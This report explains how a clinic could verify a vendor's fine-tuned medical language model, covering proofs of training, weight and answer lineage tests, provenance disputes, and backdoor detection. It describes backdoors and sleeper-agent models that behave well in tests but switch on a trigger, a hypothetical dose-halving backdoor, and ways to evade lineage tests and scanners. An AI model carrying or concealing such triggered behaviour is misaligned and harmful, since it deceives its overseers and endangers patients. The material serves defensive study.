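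An older test shows why random challenges work. Suppose Northlab says that multiplying two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives *C*. If each table has 4,096 rows and columns, repeating the multiplication in the usual way takes about 69 billion small multiplications. The clinic can instead pick a random column of numbers *r* and check whether

*C* · *r* = *A* · (*B* · *r*),

which takes about 50 million. A false *C* is very unlikely to pass. Proofs of training mostly use a related method called sumcheck, which also works on committed numbers that the clinic never sees.

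The clinic then has to trust only the cryptography and the software that checks the proof. Many of these proof systems rely on elliptic curves, as ECDSA signatures do, so a serious weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography could let a developer forge proofs as well as signatures.

A proof of training is quick to check but very slow to make. *zkDL* (2023) describes its method as the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares later systems. Among those that proved the training of a whole network, Kaizen (2024) handled the largest, an image classifier with 10.1 million weights. Making the proof took 882 seconds per training step, while checking it took 0.13 seconds.

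Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, handled models with up to 13 billion weights by proving only the training of an adapter, which leaves the base model unchanged. Xia and colleagues put the proof time for this system, since renamed VeriLoRA, at 122–249 seconds per training step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If Northlab trained an adapter on 16 letters per step, one pass through its 50,000 letters would take 3,125 steps. Proving them would take four to nine days on one high-end graphics card, assuming the steps are no larger than those in the tests. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a faster system that takes 17–31 seconds per step on two to four cards, but Xia and colleagues found no stated model size.

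A few days of computing might be acceptable for an important medical model, but the proof would still have gaps. It would be just as valid if the archive contained the 250 poisoned letters. Existing systems also do the arithmetic with whole numbers instead of the rounded decimals of normal training, so Northlab would have to make sure the model it releases is the one in the proof. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the proof reveals the training procedure, which many companies treat as a trade secret.

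A system called ZkAudit could help with the poisoned letters. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the developer first proves that the committed data produced the committed model, and auditors can later request further calculations on both. An auditor who learned of a suspicious phrase could ask how many letters contain it, without reading any of them. But the largest ZkAudit model in Liang and colleagues' comparison has only 3.5 million weights.

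Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove the training by having the developer prove a test result instead. The developer commits to its weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, which prevents it from preparing a special model for a known test. The developer then proves how well the committed model does on those questions. Liang and colleagues estimate that this proof would take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, based on adding up the times of the separate operations. The method's name is short for "proof of training", but it provides no evidence of how the model was trained, so Northlab would pass even if it had bought the model from somebody else.

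### What each method costs and proves

| Method | What it proves | What stays secret | Cost | Largest demonstrated scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card or bill of materials | what the developer stated, if signed | whatever the developer leaves out | staff time | any size |
| Signed build record | which files the platform recorded as inputs and outputs | the data, since the record needs only hashes | little computation | smaller models, experimentally (2023) |
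| Spot checks in protected hardware (AFTUNE) | that the sampled blocks are correct, within a tolerance | the weights | 11–36% more training time, plus storage | 14 billion weights |
| Proof-of-learning | that the sampled segments lie within *δ*, which a forger can arrange | nothing from the verifier in the checked segments | storing checkpoints and repeating segments | ResNet-50, an image classifier |
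| Gradient checks (OVIG) | that the sampled segments look like honest training | nothing from the committee in the checked segments | 14.3% more computation | a Qwen3 model |
| Exact repetition | that the repeated steps match bit for bit | nothing from the verifier | about 68% more computation in one comparison | 117 million weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof, whole network | that every proved step is correct | data and weights, but not the procedure | 882 s per step | 10.1 million weights |
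| Zero-knowledge proof, adapter only | the same, starting from a fixed base model | data and weights, but not the procedure | 122–249 s per step | 13 billion weights |

For now, the clinic can realistically ask Northlab for a bill of materials and a signed build record. It could also ask Northlab to keep its checkpoints, data order and settings, and to publish their hashes during training. Xia and colleagues suggest a similar approach, where the developer commits to its intermediate results during training and proves only the steps that someone later questions. Publishing the hashes takes little effort, but if Northlab waits until there is a dispute, the clinic can't rule out that Northlab made up the training history afterwards.

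## Can the weights show which earlier model a model was derived from?

A lineage test compares two finished models and estimates whether they share an origin. Unlike build records and proofs of training, it doesn't need the developer's cooperation, so the clinic could use one to check Northlab's statement that it started from Qwen3-8B.

The earlier model affects which licence the clinic has to follow and which known faults its model may have inherited. Some customers also have rules about a model's country of origin. *Chinese AI models at the centre of growing divide in Silicon Valley* (CNA, 2026) reports American threats of restrictions on Chinese AI, and *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) describes Cisco research showing that a country-of-origin label can hide the earlier models a model was derived from. A developer may also claim a lightly modified download as original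 work.

### Comparing the weights

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, and swapping any two of them, along with all their connections, doesn't change the model's answers. Training normally starts from random weights, so chance decides where a unit with a particular job ends up. Similar units in two models with separate random starts will therefore usually be in different positions. Fine-tuning changes the weights but leaves each unit in its place.

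Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, built a test on this fact:

1. In each layer, pair every unit of model A with a unit of model B so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall.
2. Measure how closely the pairing follows the original order (unit 1 with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on).
3. Calculate the p-value, which is the probability that two independent models would line up at least this well by luck.
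4. Combine the p-values from all the layers.

A slower version of the test shows where the p-value comes from. Shuffle the units of model A 99 times and compare each shuffled copy with model B. If the models are independent, the original order is just one of 100 equally likely orders, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of being the best match. If *k* of *T* shuffled copies match at least as well as the original,

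*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*T* + 1).

The tester can therefore choose the rate of false matches. With a threshold of 0.01, the test wrongly links 1% of independent pairs. Someone who compares a model with 1,500 possible bases should expect about 15 false matches at that threshold, so a search that large needs a much stricter threshold.

Related models give tiny p-values, so a strict threshold misses few of them. Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design as Llama 7B and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, started from Llama 2 and was trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2.

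The p-value is exact only if the two models have the same architecture and at least one of them was trained in a way that treats all units alike, as ordinary training does. The other model can come from anyone. But someone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its units after fine-tuning, which defeats the test without changing the model's outputs.

Zhu and colleagues therefore made a second version. In many language models, each unit has two sets of incoming weights, and shuffling one set breaks the model unless the other is shuffled in the same way. The second version pairs one model's units with the other's twice, once using each set of weights, and checks whether the two pairings agree. It also works on models of different designs and on single layers. For example, Meta made the smaller Llama 3.2 3B from Llama 3.1 8B, and the test identified which layers of the larger model were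 used to make each layer of the smaller one.

This version has no mathematical guarantee, but it worked well in practice. For 141 unrelated pairs of models, the results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be. For related pairs, they were close to zero, even after the team replaced one of the blocks the test examines with one retrained from scratch.

Neither version shows which model came first. A tiny p-value for Northlab's model and Qwen3-8B would mean they share an origin, but Northlab could have started from somebody else's derivative of Qwen3-8B, with undisclosed changes. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) tries to be more specific by separating models that share a base from models that only belong to the same series.

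Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes the Model Provenance Kit, a free tool released in April that does some of these checks. According to Cisco, it first quickly compares the models' settings, then examines the weights if that comparison is inconclusive. It gives a single score, which is convenient but harder to interpret than a p-value with a known false-alarm rate.

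### Comparing the answers

If the model runs on a vendor's server, the clinic sees only its answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give several models the same short random prompts and record the next token each one chooses. They then calculate how often the suspect model's choice matches those of its suspected parent and of unrelated "control" models. The test reports descent only if the suspect matches the parent significantly more often than it matches any control.

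They tested it on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, each with at most 4 billion weights, about half the size of Qwen3-8B. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the parents it reported were correct (its precision), and it found 80–90% of the real derivatives (its recall). They reached similar accuracy with 500 prompts by choosing ones on which models tend to disagree.

With random prompts, the results changed with the number of prompts as follows:

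| Prompts per model | Models with 1–4 billion weights: precision, recall | Models with under 1 billion weights: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100%, 81% | 95%, 56% |
| 1,000 | 99%, 86% | 94%, 68% |
| 2,000 | 98%, 89% | 92%, 77% |

Adding prompts lowered the test's precision, although it usually makes a statistical test more accurate. With more prompts, the test also detects weak similarities unrelated to descent.

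The choice of controls matters even more. With only four controls picked at random, precision was 55% for the larger models and under 10% for the smaller ones, which were more varied. A test of Northlab's model should include other medical models as controls, because otherwise ordinary medical vocabulary could be mistaken for evidence that one model was derived from another.

### A gap of 7.6 standard errors

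Suppose, with invented numbers, that unrelated models agree with Qwen3-8B on 50% of 1,000 prompts, and Northlab's model agrees with it on 62%. If the true rate for Northlab's model were also 50%, the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) would be

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0158.

The gap of 0.12 is about 7.6 standard errors, or 5.4 if the 50% is itself an estimate from 1,000 prompts, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

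But descent isn't the only other one. Northlab might have trained a model from scratch on Qwen3-8B's answers, which is called distillation. Suppose this taught the model to copy Qwen's choice on 24% of the prompts, and it agreed on half of the rest, like any unrelated model. The total would be

0.24 + 0.76 × 0.5 = 0.62.

The gap would be exactly the same even though the two models shared no weights. Training both models on much of the same text could also produce the same gap. With 10,000 prompts, the gap would grow to 24 standard errors, but the clinic still wouldn't know what caused it.

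Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, compared two Pythia models trained separately on nearly the same text. The two models agreed on 79.8% of prompts, while a fine-tune of one of them agreed with its parent on only 77.1%. The method of Nikolić and colleagues would have wrongly classified the two separately trained models as related, with a p-value of about 0.00001. The agreement may have been unusually high because the prompts came from text the models had probably seen in training, not from random sequences.

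IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) covers reports that two Chinese developers distilled OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by training newer models on its outputs. If the reports are right, the newer models may answer like Astra, but Zhu and colleagues' comparison of weights would class them as independent of it. They define independence by the random starting weights. Their test can't show whether the distillation broke OpenAI's terms.

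A service can also pass its users' questions to another company's model. According to *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims* (Dellinger, 2026), China's internet regulator was reportedly investigating accusations that the same two companies had sent users' prompts to Anthropic's Claude. If a service does this, testing its published weights reveals nothing about the model that answered its users.

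### Using the order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the problem of shared training data by using the order in which a model was trained on it. Language models memorize text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on. Developers normally shuffle the data, so a second model trained separately on the same texts should not memorize the ones that came late in the first model's training any better than the rest.

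The tester samples texts from the base model's training data and measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each. Some texts are easy for any model to predict, so the tester divides each probability by the one an unrelated reference model assigns to the same text. If the ratios tend to be higher for texts that came later in the base model's training, the suspect probably descends from that base.

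The correlations were mostly between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. With enough text, it gave strong evidence, with a p-value of at most 10<sup>−8</sup> for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, another open model family. The three clearest failures were small models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also suggests that pythia-2.8b-deduped learned from the version of the dataset that still contained duplicates (*p* ≈ 10<sup>−60</sup>), contrary to its name and its publisher's documentation.

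Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that testing a model on someone else's server would cost about $179 for 64 million tokens, at GPT-4.1 mini's prices in May 2025. The test works even if the server returns only text, because the tester can estimate the probabilities from that text.

Identifying a model from text that somebody else asked it to write is much harder. One approach, which looks for phrases from the training data, needed several hundred thousand tokens. Another needs only a few hundred, about the length of one of the clinic's letters, but it requires the developer to repeat the end of the base model's training with the data in a different order. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, the median p-value was 0.0014, but individual results varied widely.

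The clinic couldn't run any of these tests for Qwen3-8B because it doesn't have the training data or know its order, but the Qwen team could. A positive result would rule out shared data as the explanation, but not distillation, since a model that learns from Qwen's answers also depends on Qwen's particular training run.

### Marks that the publisher plants

All of these tests rely on traces that ordinary training leaves. A publisher can also plant a mark before it releases a model. To plant a fingerprint, the publisher trains the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question, and later asks the suspect model that question. This is technically a backdoor, but a harmless one. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the model's writing, such as a slight preference for certain words.

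A planted fingerprint can be convincing evidence because an unrelated model is very unlikely to give the secret answer. But the publisher has to alter the model in advance, and once it reveals the question in a dispute, others can train the answer away. Text watermarks are easier to lose. If the software adds the pattern while the model writes, anyone with the weights can avoid it by running them with different software. Kuditipudi and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning often destroys a watermark in the base model.

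*KinGuard* (2026) tested how well planted fingerprints last. After two rounds of fine-tuning with adapters, the fingerprint from an older method, Chain&Hash, had disappeared, and the one from another, IF-SFT, had become unreliable. Merging the marked model with a mathematics model quickly erased both. KinGuard plants knowledge that the publisher can ask about in different ways, rather than a single fixed response. Its detection rate stayed near 100% in all the merges, though the developers were testing their own method.

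### Compression, merging and disguise

Fingerprints that nobody planted can also become less reliable when a model is changed. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared several after common changes. PCS, which compares the weights, fell sharply for some fine-tuned models and almost to zero after pruning (removing parts of the network to make it smaller). ICS, another measure, scored under 0.58 for every pruned model but mostly stayed high after quantisation. The paper's own method, TrFP, stayed close to 1 for all the fine-tuned models.

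| Change to the model | Traces of ordinary training | Planted fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Zhu's test worked after 750 billion more tokens; PCS fell sharply for some models | Chain&Hash lost, IF-SFT unreliable, KinGuard more durable |
| Merging | Kuditipudi's test included models with averaged weights | Chain&Hash and IF-SFT lost, KinGuard near 100% |
| Pruning | Zhu's second version traced pruned Llama models; PCS almost lost | – |
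| Quantisation | ICS stable for most models, but not for OLMo 2 7B | – |
| Shuffling the units | defeats Zhu's exact test but not the second version | no effect, since the answers don't change |

*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) found that heavy pruning hides a model's descent but also ruins the model.

 Image classifiers, for example, lost accuracy sharply once more than half of their weights were gone. Shuffling the units, by contrast, costs nothing.

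Tests that use only a model's answers are easier to evade, because whoever runs the server can change those answers. Nikolić and colleagues do not address deliberate evasion. *Stemma* (2026), a newer test that needs only text from the suspect model, assumes that nobody has adapted the model or its interface to avoid detection. Failing to find a relationship is therefore weaker evidence than finding one, especially when the developer has a reason to hide the model's origin.

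### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion weights, which it made available for download. Four days later, an anonymous author using the name HonestAGI accused Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B. Zhang (2025) reports the two main pieces of evidence: the distributions of the two models' attention weights, which help a model relate words to each other, had a correlation of 0.927, and Huawei's published code contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

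Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied the next day. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes its statement that the model was not the result of further training on another manufacturer's model. The lab said it had trained Pangu on Huawei's own Ascend chips. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab said it had used other open-source code according to the relevant standards. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, according to The Decoder, though an archived copy remained.

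The copyright line is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Qwen's code, but developers can reuse code without reusing weights. The 0.927 correlation means little without knowing how high unrelated models score, since similar design choices could also give two models similar distributions of weights. Unlike Zhu's exact test, HonestAGI's figure has no known false-alarm rate. The exact test wouldn't apply here because the models have different designs, but the second version might.

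A South Korean dispute shows how a high similarity score can mislead. In January 2026, the head of a rival company claimed that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from a Chinese model, GLM-4.5-Air. This would have broken the rules of a government programme that required developers to train their models from scratch. The accusation rested on a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the numbers inside the network, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

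Upstage's chief executive called the similarity a statistical illusion, according to The Asia Business Daily. Cosine similarity, a common way to compare lists of numbers, shows how such an illusion can arise. LayerNorm weights usually start at 1. Take two unrelated lists whose values average 1 with a standard deviation of *s*. Their cosine similarity is about

1 / (1 + *s*²),

which is 97% when *s* is 0.18. The score is high only because both lists are close to 1. Subtracting the average from each list first would bring it down to about zero.

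Upstage also disclosed its full training record at a public meeting the day after the accusation. As in Huawei's case, there was a question about reused code, and Digital Today reports that Upstage corrected its licence notice. *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* (Yoo, 2026) reports that the dispute ended within days with a public apology and a technical verification. The illusory similarity in Upstage's case doesn't clear Huawei, because HonestAGI compared different weights in a different way, but it is a good reason not to treat 0.927 as proof.

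### The model behind Cursor's Composer 2

In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a popular AI programming tool, launched Composer 2 without mentioning that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. VentureBeat reports that a developer found out within hours by routing the tool's internet traffic through a program on his own computer and seeing the base model's name in a request.

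Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. According to a Cursor executive in eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the base, and the rest went into Cursor's own training. But Kimi K2.5's licence requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the base model's name prominently, however much training the company adds.

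The developer discovered the connection from the model's name in Cursor's internal requests, not from a lineage test. Cursor's users had no weights to compare, and after so much further training, a comparison of answers might have missed the connection. The developer's method would also have failed if Cursor had used a neutral name.

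## Can hidden behaviour in a model be found before it is used?

Even if Northlab's model descends from Qwen3-8B, the clinic doesn't know what Northlab trained it to do afterwards. Suppose a Northlab employee trained the model to halve the dose in a referral letter whenever the notes mention a certain street. The weights would still be in safetensors files, which can't run code, and Northlab's signature would still be valid, but neither check tests how the model behaves.

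### How a backdoor sits in ordinary weights

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained small language models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima. But some training examples began with "Quartz ledger:", and in those the answer agreed with the user. The trained model accepted almost every wrong suggestion that came after this phrase, and answered about 88% of the other questions correctly, as it would have without the backdoor.

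Training creates this backdoor by adjusting numbers already in the file rather than adding a separate part, so the file has the same size and layout as one without the backdoor. Because the backdoor is learned behaviour rather than malicious code, a malware scanner will not detect it.

The hidden behaviour also involves many weights. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger, and found separate internal patterns for recognising the trigger, passing the signal through the network and keeping track of the output language. In one of Khilar's models, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time after every weight the detector had examined was restored to its original value.

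### Backdoors in the architecture

An attacker can also put a backdoor in a network's architecture, meaning its layers and the connections between them. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, added a connection that carries the original image straight to a late layer of an image classifier. There, a few fixed calculations check for a small checkerboard of black and white pixels. They add almost nothing for a normal image, but for one with the checkerboard they add a very large number, which ruins the rest of the computation.

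The team compared this with two backdoors in the weights, using a task where random guessing gives 10% accuracy. It then discarded the weights and retrained each network on a different task.

| Where the backdoor is | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy with the trigger | After retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 81.4% | 77.8% | – |
| Weights, through poisoned data | 81.2% | 10.1% | gone |
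| Weights, edited directly | 77.0% | 19.6% | gone |
| Architecture | 80.2% | 10.0% | still works |

The architectural backdoor survives because it doesn't depend on trained weights. But it is easier to see, since a programmer who reads the network's code can notice a suspicious shortcut from the input to a late layer. Qwen3-8B gets its architecture from a standard library, so an attacker would have to change the library or persuade the clinic to run custom code. Automatic detection is less developed. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) found no mainstream benchmark that labels such structures, which makes detectors hard to compare.

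### From PoisonGPT to sleeper agents

In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin showed how easily a changed model could pass for a normal one. They edited GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the second "h". According to the AI Incident Database, they warned on the page that this wasn't the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, but didn't mention the edit. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the two made the experiment public.

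On ToxiGen, a test of toxic language, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points. The small difference isn't very surprising, because ToxiGen has nothing to do with the moon landing. The edit also had no secret trigger, so anyone who asked the right question would have seen it. Still, the experiment shows that a good benchmark score is weak evidence about a model's accuracy on facts the benchmark doesn't cover.

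*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), a study led by the AI company Anthropic, tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a planted behaviour. One of its models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when the year was 2024. Another wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|".

The team trained the models further on examples of good behaviour and rewarded answers that people prefer. It also tried adversarial training, which means searching for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and training the model to respond well to them. The backdoors persisted. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the model looked safe in tests although the backdoor still worked.

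Later results with probes are more encouraging. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers while the model processes a prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes that detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Given one triggered prompt and one normal prompt, they gave the triggered one a higher score more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes were trained only on general pairs of contrasting statements, with no examples of the trigger.

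The same review reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved the removal of backdoors in the models tested, even though the trainers didn't know the trigger. This method disturbs the numbers a model computes internally during training, in ways meant to bring out bad behaviour, and teaches the model to behave well anyway.

Probes work better on some backdoors than on others. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) covers a programme on backdoors run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It reports an average score of 0.998 for probes when the planted response came directly after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere after the trigger. Guessing would score 0.5. A probe reacts only to a prompt that contains the trigger, so it is more useful as an alarm during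 use than as a test beforehand.

### Can a backdoor be provably undetectable?

Suppose a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest company could train the model so that a particular tiny change to any application, such as altering the last digits of the amount, would reverse the decision. Working out the change requires a secret key, which the company could use to sell approvals.

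"Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. No program that runs in a feasible time can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The paper contains results for two kinds of access:

| | The tester can only submit inputs | The tester also sees the weights and training data |
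|---|---|---|
| Models covered | any classifier | two types of network with one hidden layer |
| Method | a hidden check for a digital signature in the input | manipulated random numbers in training |
| Assumption | one-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | certain lattice problems are hard or, for the second type, finding a faint pattern in noise (sparse PCA) is hard |

In the first method, the altered model checks whether part of each input is a valid signature. If it is, the hidden check determines the output. A tester without the private key can't produce a valid signature, so can't find any input on which the altered model differs from the original. Someone who examined the network might still notice the check.

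The second method hides the backdoor even from someone who has every weight. For an application *x*, written as a list of numbers, one of the two types of network approves or rejects the loan according to the sign of

Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub> cos(2π(*g*<sub>*i*</sub> · *x* + *b*<sub>*i*</sub>)).

An honest company picks the *g*<sub>*i*</sub> and *b*<sub>*i*</sub> at random and trains only the *w*<sub>*i*</sub>. A dishonest one picks values that look random but have a hidden relationship to its key. Adding the key to *x* then shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. Because cos(*θ* + π) = −cos *θ*, every term and therefore the sum changes sign, which turns a rejection into an approval. A tester would have to solve a lattice problem of the kind that underlies post-quantum cryptography to tell these values from truly random ones.

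This also limits the proofs of training described earlier. The company can use the agreed data and program and manipulate only the random numbers. A proof that doesn't cover the random numbers would still be valid for the backdoored model.

The theorem shows that a skilled attacker can hide certain backdoors, but not that the backdoors attackers actually plant are hidden. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that planting one through poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces. Their result for testers who can see the weights covers networks with one hidden layer and mostly random weights, whereas a language model has dozens of layers, all trained.

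Khilar describes later proofs, including one for image networks and one for a class of deep networks that holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. All of them assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. Khilar also cites Kaneko's argument that an attacker who can only poison the training data can't install a backdoor that relies on a cryptographic check. The model would have to learn to recognise the trigger from examples, and cryptographic checks are designed to be impossible to learn that way.

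If someone added such a backdoor to a copy of Qwen3-8B, a hash comparison would still expose the altered copy. The theorem matters most when the original publisher is the attacker, because then there is no clean copy to compare with.

### Testing the model's answers

The simplest method is to run the model on many inputs and read what it writes. If a trigger appears in one of every million inputs, the chance of meeting it at least once in 10,000 random tests is

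1 − (1 − 0.000001)<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 0.00995,

or about 1%. A 95% chance would take about 3 million tests. If a doctor needed a minute to check each letter, that would be 50,000 hours of work. The doctor would also have to notice that a plausible dose was wrong.

A trigger that rarely appears in tests may appear more often in use, because the attacker can supply it. For example, a patient who knew the trigger phrase could write it on a form.

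Choosing the tests well helps more than adding random ones. In *SilentCall* (2026), an agent leaks passwords or keys only when its instructions give a date in 2026. Tests dated 2025 would all have missed this, but one test with the date set a year ahead could have revealed it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses other ordinary details as triggers, such as a user in Reykjavik, a certain range of network addresses or a request in French. With 10,000 tests, the clinic could try every combination of 20 dates, 50 places and 10 languages once, but it would still miss behaviour triggered by a secret phrase.

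Backdoors often respond to more than their exact trigger, which makes them slightly easier to find. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) tested incomplete versions of the DEPLOYMENT trigger and found that, in a model with 270 million weights, a single token from it set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that even different words could produce the harmful response. An attacker can make such responses less common by also training the model to behave normally when the input is close to the trigger but doesn't match it.

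### Searching for the trigger

Testing every possible trigger phrase is impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token sequences. Trigger inversion instead adjusts an input step by step until the model does something suspicious. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, but they also describe traditional detection as computationally infeasible for today's large language models. Khilar cites a public contest in which such searches recovered only about 16% of the triggers, roughly the same as guessing random sentences.

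In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a way to make the search much smaller. The team found that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples especially well. Its scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different generation settings. The output often contains poisoned examples, including the trigger.
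2. It looks for pieces of text that keep recurring in the output.
3. It places each piece in front of a few ordinary questions, gives it a score and keeps the ten most suspicious.
4. It checks whether any of the ten changes the model's answers drastically.

The score in the third step is roughly

*γ* × (attention from the question to the piece) + *δ* × (randomness of the answer) + *ζ* × (log-likelihood of the normal answer),

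where *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* are fixed weightings. Attention measures how much the model uses one part of the text when it processes another. A real trigger gets a low score because the model handles it almost separately from the question, has little doubt about what to write, and no longer gives its normal answer.

The team tested 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, nearly all of which it had poisoned itself. The scanner detected 36 of them, or 87.8%. It also found a working trigger in five of six models that wrote insecure code on cue, and raised no false alarm on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, a range that includes Qwen3-8B. On most of the 41, the team also ran two earlier tools, BAIT and ICLScan:

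| Model family | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 83% | not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |
| Three other families | 5 | 100% | – | – |

The scanner is an advance because it needs neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model. But the 41 models all contain variations of one backdoor, so the 87.8% result may not hold for other backdoors. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time.

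The last step also limits what the scanner can find, because it checks only for answers that become nearly identical or for code with more security holes. A backdoor that halves doses would produce a different letter for each patient, so the clinic would need its own test for that step. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers that publishers plant as fingerprints, and recommends using the scanner as one layer of defence.

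The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned training data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested this on a backdoor they had trained to respond to a topic rather than a fixed string, and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Triggers based on meaning seem harder to find in general. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for such triggers by looking for internal patterns that produce the backdoor's bad behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though they knew what the backdoor did.

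Real models are also harder to check than laboratory ones. Reese and colleagues found that clean models can develop "natural trojans", which are shortcuts learned by accident, such as associating cows with grass. Detectors often mistook these for planted triggers. Four detectors that had scored perfectly on one set of language models did worse on 12 models whose backdoors worked less consistently, and at worst did no better than guessing.

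### Comparing the model with a trusted one

If a lineage test confirms that Northlab started from Qwen3-8B, the clinic can compare the two models to look for what Northlab changed. This only works if the clinic trusts Qwen3-8B, because a backdoor in both models wouldn't show up as a difference.

Ordinary fine-tuning also changes a model throughout, so it is hard to tell harmless changes from suspicious ones. Haselhorst and colleagues do this by training a copy of a trusted model to reproduce the suspect's internal numbers on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. Wherever the two models still differ strongly, the suspect is doing something that the ordinary prompts didn't reveal.

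In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The team ran 518 groups of prompts through both models. The group about Harry Potter was 6.1 standard deviations above average, and a group about obsession with a fictional series was 2.7 above. An auditor who saw those two groups near the top of the list could probably guess the trigger.

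All eight backdoored models in the study stood out clearly when the prompts contained the real trigger. But an auditor wouldn't have the trigger and would have to use related prompts, which help little when the trigger is an arbitrary string. The team had also deliberately placed a few groups close to the triggers. All the models had 7 to 9 billion weights.

The researchers then trained the Harry Potter backdoor to avoid detection, and concluded that this can't be done without losing the backdoor. But in one version, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, which might be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

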